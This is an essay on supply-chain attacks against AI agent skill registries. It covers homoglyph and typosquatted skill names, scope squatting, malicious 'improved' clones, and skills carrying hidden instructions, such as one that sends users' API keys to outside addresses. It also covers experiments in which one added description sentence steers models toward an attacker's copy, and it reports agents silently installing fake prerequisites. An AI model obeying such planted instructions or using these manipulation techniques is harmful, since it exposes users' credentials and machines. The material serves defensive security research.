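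The Cyrillic "copy" is the hardest of the four to reject. All its letters come from one alphabet, so it would pass a check for mixed alphabets, and `сору` is also a form of the Russian word for litter. Few names can be spelled this way, because Cyrillic has close matches for only about eleven lowercase Latin letters, including a, c, e, o, p, x and y. It has no common match for the d, f, r, n or g in `pdf-processing`. Short commands such as `copy` or `access` are easier to imitate.

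Lookalike characters can also get a name past a list of reserved words. aigent applies NFKC normalization to a name and rejects it if any hyphen-separated part is "claude" or "anthropic". This catches `claude-helper`, even in full-width letters. But aigent accepts the name if its first letter is a Cyrillic "с", because NFKC doesn't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones.

### Look-alikes within ASCII

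An ASCII rule stops all four imitations, but `htm1-export` still resembles `html-export`, `d0cx-tools` resembles `docx-tools`, and `forrn-filler` resembles `form-filler`. All three lookalikes are valid even under the narrowest reading of the specification. The ban on capitals helps a little because it removes the capital I that can stand in for a lowercase l and makes a zero easier to spot, since a zero is usually taller than a lowercase o.

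The font affects how well these imitations work. Programming fonts usually draw 1 and l differently, and many put a slash or dot in the zero. In a terminal, where every character has the same width, "rn" takes two columns and "m" only one. On a web page with a proportional font, "rn" can look like "m". A user who picks a skill on a registry's website may therefore miss a difference that would be plain in the terminal where the agent runs.

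*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) examines ways to hide a watermark in text by swapping characters. It measures separately whether a reader, a mixed-alphabet detector and Unicode's list of restricted characters would catch each swap, and the results often differ. A letter from another alphabet can look identical, depending on the font, and still set off the detector. Full-width and similar variants never set it off, but they often look wider or differently styled. A person can therefore easily notice a full-width skill name that a check for mixed alphabets alone would miss.

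### What a person, a program and a model receive

The Latin "o" and the Cyrillic "о" look alike to a person, but a program that compares strings exactly will treat them as different because their stored bytes differ. In UTF-8, the most common encoding, the Latin letter is the single byte 6F and the Cyrillic letter is the two bytes D0 BE. Before text reaches a language model, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each piece with a number, so the model receives those numbers rather than glyphs or bytes.

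| Change to the name | Person | Exact comparison | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic o | Usually sees no difference | Different | Different pieces, usually smaller |
| Full-width letters | Sees wider letters | Different, unless the program applies NFKC first | Different pieces, unless the tokenizer applies NFKC |
| Zero-width space | Sees no difference | Different | Usually extra pieces |
| "rn" for "m" | Depends on the font | Different | Usually different pieces |

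The exact comparison protects users in some cases. Someone who types `/pdf-processing` on an English keyboard gets the skill spelled in Latin letters. In Claude Code, the permission rule `Skill(pdf-processing)` wouldn't cover the Cyrillic imitation, so the user would normally see a permission prompt before the model used it. But the prompt would show what looks like a name the user has already approved, and many would probably approve it again. The comparison also doesn't help someone who clicks on a search result, copies an install command from a web page or picks the skill from a menu.

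Tokenizers split familiar words into a few large pieces. *SilverSpeak* (2024), a study of using homoglyphs to evade detectors of AI-written text, explains that the text used to build common tokenizers rarely mixes alphabets within a word, so an altered word usually breaks into smaller pieces. In one of its examples, changing 10% of the characters altered 70% of the tokenization. The model therefore receives evidence that the name is unusual, which a person looking at the screen doesn't get.

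Smaller pieces don't necessarily stop the model from understanding the word. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each that differed only in their tokenizers. They asked the models simple multiple-choice questions such as "The capital of France is", first in ordinary English and then with some letters replaced by homoglyphs. They measured the loss as

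(A − B) / A,

where A is the accuracy on the ordinary questions and B the accuracy on the altered ones. The average loss was 11%, so a model that had answered 95% of the questions correctly would fall to about 85%. With different tokenizers the loss ranged from 3% to 28%.

These models mostly recognized words with foreign letters in them. If larger models do too, a model reading the catalog is almost as likely to choose a skill named `pdf-prоcessing` as one spelled normally, particularly since the description can be in ordinary letters. The exact figures are less reliable, because the English part of the benchmark has on average about 28 examples for each type of alteration, so a loss of 3% is roughly one question. The training text was in English, Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi, and a commercial model trained on a lot of Russian may handle Cyrillic letters differently.

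Full-width letters and other special Unicode styles caused a much larger average loss of 53%. The exception was the model with the tokenizer from XGLM, an older multilingual model, which lost only 11% because that tokenizer applies NFKC. The tokenizer also can't represent the styled characters. A model with such a tokenizer would receive the full-width and ordinary forms of `pdf-processing` as the same tokens, and it couldn't write the full-width form.

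### Whether models notice

Understanding an altered word is different from noticing the alteration. The closest experiment concerns web links. In *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Kong, Peng and colleagues (2025) had an attacker-controlled travel assistant recommend a link to a second agent, the auditor, which judged the link's risk. One link was google.com with a Cyrillic "o". They ran each test ten times with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on three platforms for building groups of agents.

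With no added defence, the agents accepted the homograph in all ten runs on the platform CAMEL, in four on AutoGen and in none on MetaGPT. Acceptance alone doesn't show that the agents mistook the link for Google's, since they might have accepted any link. For comparison, the researchers also tried an unfamiliar attacker-owned domain with an innocuous name. On CAMEL the agents rejected that domain every time, which suggests that the homograph's resemblance to Google's address made the difference. On MetaGPT they accepted the unfamiliar domain every time, so the odd letter may have led them to reject the homograph. On AutoGen they accepted the unfamiliar domain in eight runs, twice as often as the homograph.

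The same model thus seemed to react to the foreign letter in one setting but not in another. Adding instructions meant to make the agents more careful didn't reliably help either. On AutoGen, one of the three defences reduced acceptance of the homograph from 40% to zero, and the other two raised it to 100%. None of them was designed for deceptive links. The write-up also contradicts itself about the first of these defences, which cannot detect homographs according to the text but stopped every one according to the table. The results show that an agent can accept a homograph, but with ten runs per test and a model from 2024, they don't establish a rate for current agents choosing skills.

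*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) comes from teachers' efforts to write exam questions that students can read but chatbots can't. To find useful characters, the researchers asked popular models about each candidate and kept those the models didn't recognise. The paper reports that the models often recognise a homoglyph and replace it with the ordinary character, though most failed to recognise one look-alike of the digit 7 that people could read easily. These results are direct evidence that models sometimes restore the ordinary spelling, but they concern how models read exam questions, not the names models write in commands.

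### What happens if the model retypes the name

Restoring the ordinary spelling helps a model understand a sentence, but it could make the client look up a different skill from the one the model picked. For example, the catalog might list the imitation with the Cyrillic "o", and the model might pick it and pass its name to the activation tool. If the model copies the name exactly, the client loads the malicious skill. If the model writes an ordinary "o", the client looks up `pdf-processing` and loads the trusted skill if the user has it, but otherwise finds nothing.

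In that case retyping works against the attacker, but it can help the attacker when the trusted skill is the one with the unusual spelling. A Russian publisher might have an honest skill named `сору` in Cyrillic letters, and an attacker could publish one named `copy` in Latin letters. A model that selected the Russian skill but wrote its name in Latin letters would activate the attacker's skill. The same could happen at installation if an agent read the Russian name on a web page and typed the command itself. This attack is hypothetical, and it would need a trusted skill whose name has a Latin look-alike.

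The problem remains if the model opens a file path instead of passing a name, because the path normally ends in a folder whose name contains the same unusual letters. The catalog could give each skill a short number for the model to repeat. The client would then look up the exact skill by number, even if the model changed the spelling of the name.

Research on copying gives some reason to expect errors. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains that training rewards a model for predicting each token well on average, which doesn't guarantee an exact copy. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that even leading models have trouble reproducing strings of only two symbols. But those studies test raw strings and long blocks of data, and a skill's name is short. A model is more likely to get a name wrong because the ordinary spelling is far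 more common in its training text than the one with a foreign letter.

None of these experiments gave a model a skill name to copy. A simple test would put a name with one Cyrillic letter in the catalog, ask for a task that needs the skill, and compare the code points in the model's tool call with those in the catalog. Running it with and without the ordinary name in the catalog would show whether models retype the name, choose the other skill, or warn the user.

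### No documented case among real skills

No skill with a homograph name appears to have been documented in real use. *MCP-38* (2026) lists look-alike characters among the ways to imitate a trusted tool in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services, but gives no observed case. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) mentions skill names that are a "near-homograph" of a popular one, but its example is `weahter-api`, a misspelling in Latin letters.

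In early 2026, Embrace The Red scanned the skills on ClawHub and in OpenAI's collection for invisible Unicode characters and found nothing clearly malicious. Most hits came from emoji, and a few were test cases for security scanners. The scan was meant to find instructions hidden in a skill's text, an attack the researcher had shown to work by adding a hidden command to one of OpenAI's skills. It wouldn't have detected a visible Cyrillic letter in a skill's name.

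Attackers may not have needed homographs, since a misspelling is easier to produce and passes even the strictest character rule. Many registries also take their publisher names from GitHub, which allows only ASCII letters, digits and hyphens in account names, so an attacker there can use a non-ASCII letter to imitate a skill's name but not its publisher's. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist, because it isn't clear that anyone has searched the registries for them. Listing every skill name that contains a letter outside a–z would take little effort, and a person could then separate the legitimate Russian and Chinese names from the imitations.

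## Misspellings, copies and false official names

The documented attacks on people who install skills use names in ordinary letters. An attacker can misspell a trusted name, add a word to it, claim its publisher's name, republish the skill under a similar name, or register a name that a language model has made up. Here is each method applied to the trusted skill `example-org/pdf-processing`:

| Method | Example | Who is likely to accept the name |
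|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | `pdf-procesing`, from a stranger's account | A person who mistypes or skims the name |
| Adding a plausible word | `pdf-processing-pro` | A person or an agent that takes it for a newer or fuller version |
| Scope squatting | `@example-org/form-filler`, from an account that example-org doesn't own | A person or an agent that treats the prefix as proof of the publisher |
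| Republishing a copy | `pdf-processor`, with the trusted skill's files and one altered script | A person who tries it and finds that it works, or an agent that reads the copied description |
| Registering an invented name | `pdf-form-extractor`, which nobody had published until the attacker saw models suggest it | An agent that writes the install command itself |

Typosquatting relies on users mistyping or misreading a name. A name like `pdf-processing-pro` can mislead users who read it correctly, because it contains the trusted name and adds a word that suggests a paid edition. A republished copy of a skill does the job the user wanted, so the user has little reason to open its files. Attackers can also use names invented by AI models, which don't imitate a trusted skill. They ask models for help with common tasks, note which nonexistent skills the models recommend, and publish skills under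 those names. Security researchers call this slopsquatting when it targets software packages.

A malicious skill can combine several of these methods and can also rely on advertising, inflated popularity or a useful function. Reports on real campaigns often do not distinguish between them.

### ClawHavoc

In early February 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) lists 341 malicious skills, or 12% of the registry, and attributes 335 of them to one campaign. An OpenClaw bot that took part in the audit narrates the article, but a human researcher validated every finding.

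The 335 skills used nearly identical tactics. Their documentation looked professional and had a "Prerequisites" section that listed a program to install first, with the official-sounding name `openclaw-agent`. Windows users got a trojan in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners can't open. Mac users got Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent by the month to collect passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

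Koi counts 29 "ClawHub typosquats" among these skills in its text, but its full list of 335 names has 28, or 8% of the campaign. Only three of the 28 are misspellings, `clawhubb`, `clawwhub` and `cllawhub`, each with one letter doubled. By the definition in the table, typosquatting therefore accounts for less than 1% of the campaign. The other names are `clawhub`, which is the registry's exact name; `clawhub1` and `clawhubcli`, which add something to it; and 22 that consist of `clawhub-` and five random characters, such as `clawhub-6yr3b`.

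A terminal doesn't fetch skills from ClawHub when a user mistypes a command. To reach malware, the user would have to mistype the name of ClawHub's command-line program in ClawHub's own search or install command, so Koi's warning that anyone who mistypes the name will reach malware seems too strong.

Most of the other 307 names describe a task or a well-known service, such as Yahoo Finance, YouTube, Google Workspace or the prediction market Polymarket. Legitimate third-party skills also have to name the service they work with, so these names don't imitate any particular skill. They made the skills relevant to users' searches, so someone looking for help with Yahoo Finance would find them.

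Of the 335 names, 322 end in five random characters. The attackers probably generated them with a script so they could publish the same skill many times without running out of names. The suffix looks suspicious in an install command, but a ClawHub listing also has a separate display name. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes one malicious skill called simply "Yahoo Finance".

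VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, found 314 skills from that skill's publisher, an account named `hightower6eu`, and judged all of them malicious. The account name doesn't resemble any trusted publisher's, so the attacker evidently didn't need to imitate one. The skills cover the same subjects as Koi's list and use the same kind of fake setup step, so the two counts probably overlap. VirusTotal used the case to present a new feature of its scanner, and Koi's article promotes Clawdex, a skill that checks other skills against Koi's database.

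The name led the user to the skill, but the harm came from the fake prerequisite, which the attacker also had to get past the agent. Trend Micro, another security company, studied a variant that required a program called "OpenClawCLI" from a website with the same word in its address. Claude Opus 4.5 detected the trick and stopped, while with GPT-4o the agent either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install it. Both models are now old, but the difference shows that an agent can refuse a malicious skill after its user has accepted the name.

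New users could not easily tell which names were official. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), an early report on these attacks, notes that the agent had already been renamed from ClawdBot to MoltBot and then to OpenClaw. An unfamiliar name containing "claw" or "molt" could easily have passed for an official one.

The six malicious skills outside the main campaign relied less on their names. `better-polymarket` adds a plausible word to the service's name, but it also had hundreds of lines of working code for searching the market, with a backdoor among them. Using the search as intended gave the attacker access to the machine. `rankaj`, whose name means nothing, was a weather tool that sent the contents of the agent's configuration file to an outside address.

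By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. That was more than double the number in the first audit, though the share had fallen from 12% to under 8%. The new ones included PDF tools, coding agents and fake security scanners. Koi's update doesn't include a new count of names resembling ClawHub's, so the 8% figure for those names applies only to the first audit. Other totals differ widely. Li and colleagues put a single campaign at over a thousand skills, while *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a lower figure in November from the security company Acronis. These totals cover different dates and collections, and adding them together would probably count many skills more than once.

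### The `clawhud` skills

In early February, Snyk, which sells security tools for developers, scanned 3,984 skills with its own scanner. Its researchers then checked the flagged skills by hand and confirmed that 76 were malicious. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* attributes more than 40 skills to one party that created them with a program, and gives `zaycv/clawhud` as the example.

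The letters b and d are mirror images but far apart on a standard keyboard, so people are more likely to misread `clawhud` as `clawhub` than to type it by accident. A model writing `clawhub` from memory would rarely make this misspelling, but it could still pick `clawhud` from search results.

The 76 are only the malicious skills that the researchers had time to confirm, and the 40 share a pattern that may not extend to every name, so 40 out of 76 doesn't mean that about half of all malicious skills imitate ClawHub. The researchers also counted a skill again if it reappeared under another name or author. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later version of the study by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, reports that skills often reappear this way. A registry that removes one listing by name leaves the other copies in place.

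Eight of the 76 skills were still available on ClawHub when Snyk published:

| Names | What the names borrow |
|---|---|
| `clawhud`, `clawhub1` | The registry's name |
| `moltbook-lm8`, `moltbookagent` | The name of Moltbook, an online service for agents |
| `bybit-agent`, `polymarket-traiding-bot` | The names of trading services |
| `base-agent`, `publish-dist` | No obvious brand |

`polymarket-traiding-bot` misspells an ordinary word, "trading", and no trusted `polymarket-trading-bot` appears in the study, so the misspelling could simply be a mistake. Four of the eight skills are also on Koi's list, which Koi sent to ClawHub's security team.

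The researchers found more malicious skills in a GitHub repository, under names such as `clawhub`, `whatsapp-mgv` and `google-qx4`. A registry can't remove these, and a user who installs directly from GitHub doesn't see the registry's warnings.

Bitdefender, an antivirus company, also reported that attackers were cloning malicious skills and republishing them at scale with subtly changed names, according to SecHub's *OpenClaw turns to VirusTotal to boost security*. Because the copied skills were themselves malicious, the new names probably did more to keep them available after a removal than to make them resemble something the user trusted.

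### Plugins under the registry's own name

ClawHub also distributes plugins, which can contain code. In June 2026 the security company Manifold Security examined the scopes, or publisher prefixes, of the 1,508 plugins in the catalogue. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 557 of the plugins had a scope. Of these, 23 used `@openclaw/` or `@clawhub/` but belonged to unrelated accounts. All 23 were plugins, though some accounts of the finding may give the impression that they were skills.

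The publisher of `@openclaw/security-gate` spelled the scope correctly but didn't own it. Anyone who saw the name would reasonably assume that `@openclaw/security-gate` was made by OpenClaw's developers. An agent instructed to prefer well-known publishers would have even more reason to trust it.

Manifold reviewed all 23 plugins by hand and found no malicious code. Strangers could publish under an official name, but the case doesn't show that anyone used this to spread malware. HEAL Security lists several of the plugins with their owners. One account, `bibaofeng`, had four plugins about prediction markets, which ClawHub's scan rated clean, and `@clawhub/aisa-twitter-api`, which the scan rated suspicious.

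Some of the owners may not have meant to deceive anyone. A developer could have used `@clawhub/` to show where a plugin was available, without meaning to claim that ClawHub published it. The effect on users is the same, and a registry can refuse the name without proving intent.

ClawHub's documentation already required a plugin's scope to match its owner. But according to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, the registry had not reserved its official scopes for every package already published. This suggests that ClawHub had not applied the rule to some older plugins. It made changes after Manifold's disclosure.

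### Copies that became malicious later

An attacker can publish an exact copy of a useful skill and make it malicious after people install it. Zenity (2026), which sells security software for agents, announced on 6 August 2026 that it had found dozens of malicious skills in public registries. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned existing skills and later added code to steal credentials.

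In this method, the copy attracts users because it performs the task, and it passes early checks because it contains nothing malicious at that stage. A similar name could help users mistake the copy for the original, but a useful clone with an unrelated name could also attract them. To separate the effect of the name from that of the function, a researcher could compare installs of clones with similar names and clones with unrelated names.

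Zenity also found a skill that removed Claude's own `skill-creator`, which helps users write new skills, and took its place without telling the user. The result resembles the silent overwriting that Orca Security tested. The imitation helped hide the skill after installation, because a user who saw that the agent could still create skills would have no reason to suspect a replacement.

Another skill contained an instruction to install an unverified Python package. Zenity investigated and found hundreds of registered but empty packages, which it describes as typosquatting infrastructure ready for future use. A skill with an honest, original name can therefore direct an agent to a package with a deceptive one, which a check of skill names alone would miss.

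Zenity announced these findings together with AI Total, its free service that tests skills by running them in an isolated environment and recording what the agent does. Zenity argues that this method catches skills that look harmless until they run, and the cases it chose to publish support that argument. They can still be accurate, but they aren't a random sample of malicious skills.

### "Improved" copies

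Since July 2026 an attacker has published altered copies of popular skills and plugins for coding agents. The security company AIR Security described the campaign on 26 November and named it TrojanPony. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) summarises the findings. The copies include `ponytail-improved`, named after the popular `ponytail`, as well as `openclaude-improved`, `agents-council` and versions of `andrej-karpathy-skills`, which is named after a well-known AI researcher.

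The copies contained a genuine, signed updater from the text editor Notepad++ under a new file name. When it ran, it loaded a malicious library that the attacker had placed in the same folder, which installed a program to steal passwords and access tokens. `ponytail-improved` started the updater during installation, while `agents-council` started it each time the user called the skill's council function.

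The word "improved" is plausible on GitHub, where developers routinely copy a project, change it and publish their version. It explains why a second `ponytail` exists and gives users a reason to prefer it. A check for misspellings would not flag the name. An agent asked for the best version of a skill might also favour a copy labelled as better.

The copies also benefited from the originals' popularity, and a fake could do everything the original did. One malicious skill was still listed on skills.sh with three security audits marked as passed, which would have reassured a user who checked the listing.

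In November the attacker moved the same malware to desktop applications promoted by bots and to a supposed PC version of Grand Theft Auto VI. None of these relied on the name of a trusted skill, so imitating one was only one of several ways to get people to run the malware.

An earlier experiment by AIR shows how far a skill can spread through promotion. The company built a harmless test skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, according to *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026). *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) retraces the test through its GitHub records. AIR got the skill into popular marketplaces, advertised it, and later changed the content behind a link that the skill told agents to open. The scanners had checked the skill before that change, so they could not have detected the new content.

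Attackers can also fake a skill's popularity from the start. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw in ClawHub's ranking that let any attacker push a skill to the top of the registry. A top-ranked skill would appear trustworthy under almost any name. Silverfort also sells security software, but its finding matches Orca Security's.

### VirusTotal's October count

The third part of VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* appeared in October 2026 under a title beginning with "Naming". By then, VirusTotal had analysed 35,878 skills and judged 6,637 of them malicious. Of those, 62% contained no malicious code, only instructions in plain language.

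"Naming" in the title probably refers to names for malware. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), a follow-up to the third part, gives each sample a label such as `Stealer:OpenClaw/Skilldrop2e4c9dbf!sem`. The first word describes what the skill does, and the next appears to name the agent it targets. The antivirus company Antiy introduced a similar label, `Trojan/OpenClaw.PolySkill`, according to its *ClawHavoc*. Such labels let analysts group copies of a malicious skill even after its author renames it, but they don't measure how many skills imitate trusted ones.

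The follow-up does include some of the skills' own names. Four skills called `api-helper` contained a hidden instruction to send the user's API keys to an outside address. Another, `agent-hardening`, was described as checking an agent's memory for hidden text but contained hidden text itself. Both names describe a useful task, and neither obviously imitates a brand.

One sample's header lists `snyk-labs` as the author, and its hidden instruction only opens the calculator, which is a common way to demonstrate an attack safely. Snyk's researchers may have written it, or somebody else may have used their name.

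The 62% figure matters for copied skills because an attacker may only need to add a sentence to turn a trusted skill into a malicious one. In one of the samples, a tool for writing sales emails ended with an instruction to send a blind copy of every message to an outside address. The rest of such a skill, including its name, description and useful function, can be identical to the original.

By VirusTotal's figures, 18% of skills are malicious, but its collection consists of skills that people submitted to a malware scanner. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the antivirus company ESET found a far lower rate, with just over 3,000 malicious skills among roughly 900,000, or about one in 300. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, cites a Bitdefender estimate of 17% for OpenClaw skills in the platform's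 first weeks. A user's risk depends on the registry and the date, and none of these percentages is the share of skills with deceptive names.

### Installs, downloads and victims

A download means that a program fetched a skill's files, which a scanner or an automated build can also do. An install means that somebody put the skill where an agent could load it. A confirmed victim is a person or organisation whose machine ran the malicious instructions or whose data the attacker took. The figures for the larger campaigns measure different things:

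| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 250,000 | Installs of one malicious skill | Zenity |
| 1.7 million | Downloads of one family of skills | TechRadar, on Zenity's research |
| 26,000 | Agents that AIR says its harmless test skill reached | Constantin |
| 487 | Public repositories containing the TrojanPony malware | ThreatRoundup, on AIR's research |

The skill with 250,000 installs stayed undetected for several months, long enough for many people to have used it, and became one of the 150 most popular on its registry. But an attacker can inflate an install count, as Orca Security did, so the 250,000 could include many fake installs. If the skill was harmless at first, some real users may also have removed it before it changed.

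The 1.7 million downloads cover a family of skills and may count the same user several times, once for each skill or update. TechRadar's headline uses the word "victims", a stronger claim than a download count can support.

AIR reported the 26,000 figure itself, and the skill did no harm. When a skill opens a link on its author's server, the author can count the requests. This count is better evidence of use than a download count, although one agent can send several requests and scanners can also send them.

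Of the 487 repositories, 413 were forks, copies that GitHub users can make with a click. A fork keeps the malware available after GitHub deletes the original account, but the fork's owner may never have run the malware. Bots made some of the forks. Another 20 repositories belonged to a real developer, and the attacker used that developer's stolen access token to add the malware. This developer is the closest to a confirmed victim in the four figures, though the stolen token doesn't prove that the developer had installed a fake skill.

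For most campaigns, the evidence that attackers published deceptive skills is much stronger than the evidence of how many people they harmed. A registry could help by reporting how many separate accounts installed a skill after it became malicious. To learn how much the name contributed to those installations, it would also need to know whether users typed a name, searched for a task, followed an advertisement or let an agent choose.

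### Names that models invent

Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code and checked whether the packages in the code were real. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models invented more than 205,000 different names.

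An attacker can use an invented name only if models produce it again. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each of them ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can also rerun prompts to find the names that repeat.

For skills, the number of agents that ask for the attacker's invention would be roughly

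N × p × r,

where N is the number of requests for a skill, p is the chance that an agent tries to install an invented name, and r is the share of those attempts that use the name the attacker registered. Suppose 10,000 users ask for a skill to extract data from forms. If p is 5% and r is 40%, 200 agents would request the attacker's skill. If the agents invented a different name almost every time and r were only 1%, there would be 5. These values only illustrate the calculation.

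The rates measured for packages can't be used directly as p and r. The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and they were writing code, which requires naming packages. An agent that needs a skill can search a registry first, which would lower p. But the skill format is new, so a model may have seen few real skill names in training and have less to draw on when it doesn't search.

*Beware of Agentic Botnets* comes closer to this attack because it describes agents that install a skill under a slug they generated themselves, which the attack depends on. A person choosing from a list might notice that a skill is only a few days old or comes from an unknown account, but the agents in those experiments didn't give the user that chance.

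The publisher prefix makes the attack harder. If an agent invents `@example-org/pdf-form-extractor` and example-org is a real publisher, an attacker can't register that name on a registry that checks who owns the prefix, so the agent's request would fail. But if the agent invents the publisher too, the attacker can open an account under that name. The prefix also offers no protection when an install program accepts a name without a publisher.

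An attacker who registers short, obvious names may catch some requests from agents that guess a skill's name, even without ever having tested a model. The ClawHavoc list includes `updater`, `polymarkets` and `clawhubcli`, which an agent could plausibly write when asked for a skill to update software, follow prediction markets or use the registry. Nothing in the list suggests that the attackers were collecting names that models invent, and it also includes `yahoo-finance-1h2ji`, which no model would guess.

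## Which of two similar skills the model chooses

An agent asked to fill in a PDF form might have to choose between the trusted `pdf-processing` and an attacker's `pdf-processing-pro`. Because the names differ, even a client that keeps only one skill per name can keep both. The agent may find them in a registry's search results or, if the user has installed both, in the skill catalog.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) divides this choice into retrieval, which narrows a large collection to a few candidates, and selection, which picks the one to use. A registry's search engine handles retrieval, and the agent or the user then selects. In an ordinary catalog, the model sees every installed skill, so it only has to select. According to Jiang and colleagues, current systems have no explicit rule for choosing between two skills that both fit a task. They rely on similarity scores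 or the model's judgement, and an attacker can influence both through a skill's text.

### How a search ranks the two skills

A search engine such as ClawHub's compares the embedding of the query, the list of numbers that represents its meaning, with the embedding of each skill. The usual measure is cosine similarity. If every list is scaled to length 1, the similarity of a query q and a skill s is

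cos(q, s) = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + … + qₙsₙ.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. For the query (0.8, 0.6), a skill at (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and a skill at (1, 0) scores 0.80, so the first skill ranks higher.

Registries combine this similarity with other signals. To imitate ClawHub's ranking, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, used the formula

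score = word match + embedding similarity + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads).

The logarithm limits the advantage of popular skills. An average ClawHub skill had 579 downloads, and the most popular one in the test set had 41,665. The first 579 downloads add more to the score than the next 41,000, so an attacker who can fake a few hundred downloads closes more than half of the gap with a very popular skill.

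A skill's name affects its search rank mainly through word matching. `pdf-processing-pro` contains both words of the trusted name, so it should match a search for "pdf processing" about as well as the trusted skill does. A misspelling or a Cyrillic letter in "processing" could prevent that word from matching, depending on the search engine. The embedding may cover the whole SKILL.md, and the name is only a few words of that file. A copied or well-written text therefore probably helps a skill rank high more than a nearly identical name does.

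*Beware of Agentic Botnets* points out that a malicious skill must rank above the trusted one if the agent installs the top result, but only has to appear among the results if the user chooses.

Sometimes the trusted skill isn't among the search results. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), the best search of a collection of 34,000 skills had a recall of 65.5% for the top five results, so it missed about a third of the relevant skills. The agent may then load another skill anyway. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that many models still loaded skills at substantial rates when none of the 50 candidates was relevant.

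### Raising a copy in the search results

Saha and colleagues tested retrieval and selection on 100 real skills, the top 20 on ClawHub in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompts. They found that malicious instructions can often get past automated registry review.

For the retrieval test, the researchers copied each skill and added about 20 tokens to its SKILL.md, roughly 1% of the average file. A small language model proposed ways to continue the added text, and a program kept the four versions whose embeddings were closest to that of a query such as "email". These two steps were repeated until the text reached full length. The method needs only similarity scores, which anyone who pays for access to a commercial embedding model can compute.

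With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the altered copy scored higher than the original in 86.14% of cases, and its score rose by 16.4% on average. When the researchers ranked each copy against the 20 skills in its category, it reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%. A random ranking would put a skill in the top ten about 50% of the time and in the top three about 15%.

How often a copy beats the original is a poor guide to how far it rises in the ranking. Text tuned on either of two open embedding models and used against OpenAI's model also beat the original about 80% of the time. But it raised the score by only about 1%, and the copy reached the top ten in about 50% of cases, no better than chance. An attacker who wants a copy to rank highly therefore needs scores from the registry's own model or a very similar one.

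The win rate expected by chance is also harder to define for the pairwise test. It would be 50% if added text were as likely to raise the score as to lower it. However, text tuned for OpenAI's model won in fewer than a quarter of cases on the open models, so text that doesn't suit a model may usually lower the score. A control with random text of the same length would give a better baseline.

The researchers then added downloads to the score. With an average download count, the altered skills won 74.14% of comparisons. In a test based on the 50 newest skills on ClawHub, altered versions with no downloads won 94% at launch but only 40% an hour later, presumably because the originals had gained downloads. Popularity therefore gives an established skill some protection, at least where attackers can't fake it.

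These tests used short queries, and the top-ten test included only 20 competitors, whereas ClawHub had about 64,000 skills at the time. They show that a copy can rank above its original, but not how often it would reach the first page of a real search.

### Changing one sentence of the description

For the selection test, Saha and colleagues showed an agent each original skill beside a copy with one sentence added to its description. The sentence was either an instruction to choose the skill or a claim that it was better than others, actively maintained or trustworthy. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B each made 2,000 choices, covering 100 skills with four kinds of sentence and five user requests per skill.

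On average, the models chose the altered copy 77.6% of the time, about three and a half times as often as the original. All four kinds of sentence worked, and claims of superiority and direct orders worked best.

| Result | What it measures | Result by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 86.14% | How often a copy with added text scored higher than its own original in retrieval | About 50%, if added text helps as often as it harms |
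| 80% | How often the copy ranked in the top ten against its category's top 20 skills | About 50% |
| 77.6% | How often the model chose the copy with an added sentence over the original | 50% |

The 77.6% may not come from the added sentence alone. The researchers say the two skills differ only in their descriptions, but in their printed examples the altered copy's name also ends in `-pro`. One example lists the altered copy first, and the researchers don't report randomising the order. Two skills in a catalog usually need different names, but giving the suffix to the original in half of the trials would have separated its effect from that of the sentence.

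The distinction hardly matters to an attacker, who could use the suffix and the sentence together in a real imitation. But the result can't show how much each contributed.

### Name, description and order in tool experiments

Experiments on tools separate these factors better. A model chooses a tool based on its name, description and parameter schema (the list of inputs the tool accepts).

The order in which tools are listed can greatly affect which one a model uses. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 two tools with the same description and inputs, and with names that differed only in a final 1 or 2. GPT-4.1 correctly used the first-listed tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. They then showed tools in both orders and added a sentence to one tool's description, praising the tool and urging the model to use it. GPT-4.1 used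 that tool more than seven times as often as the one with the original description.

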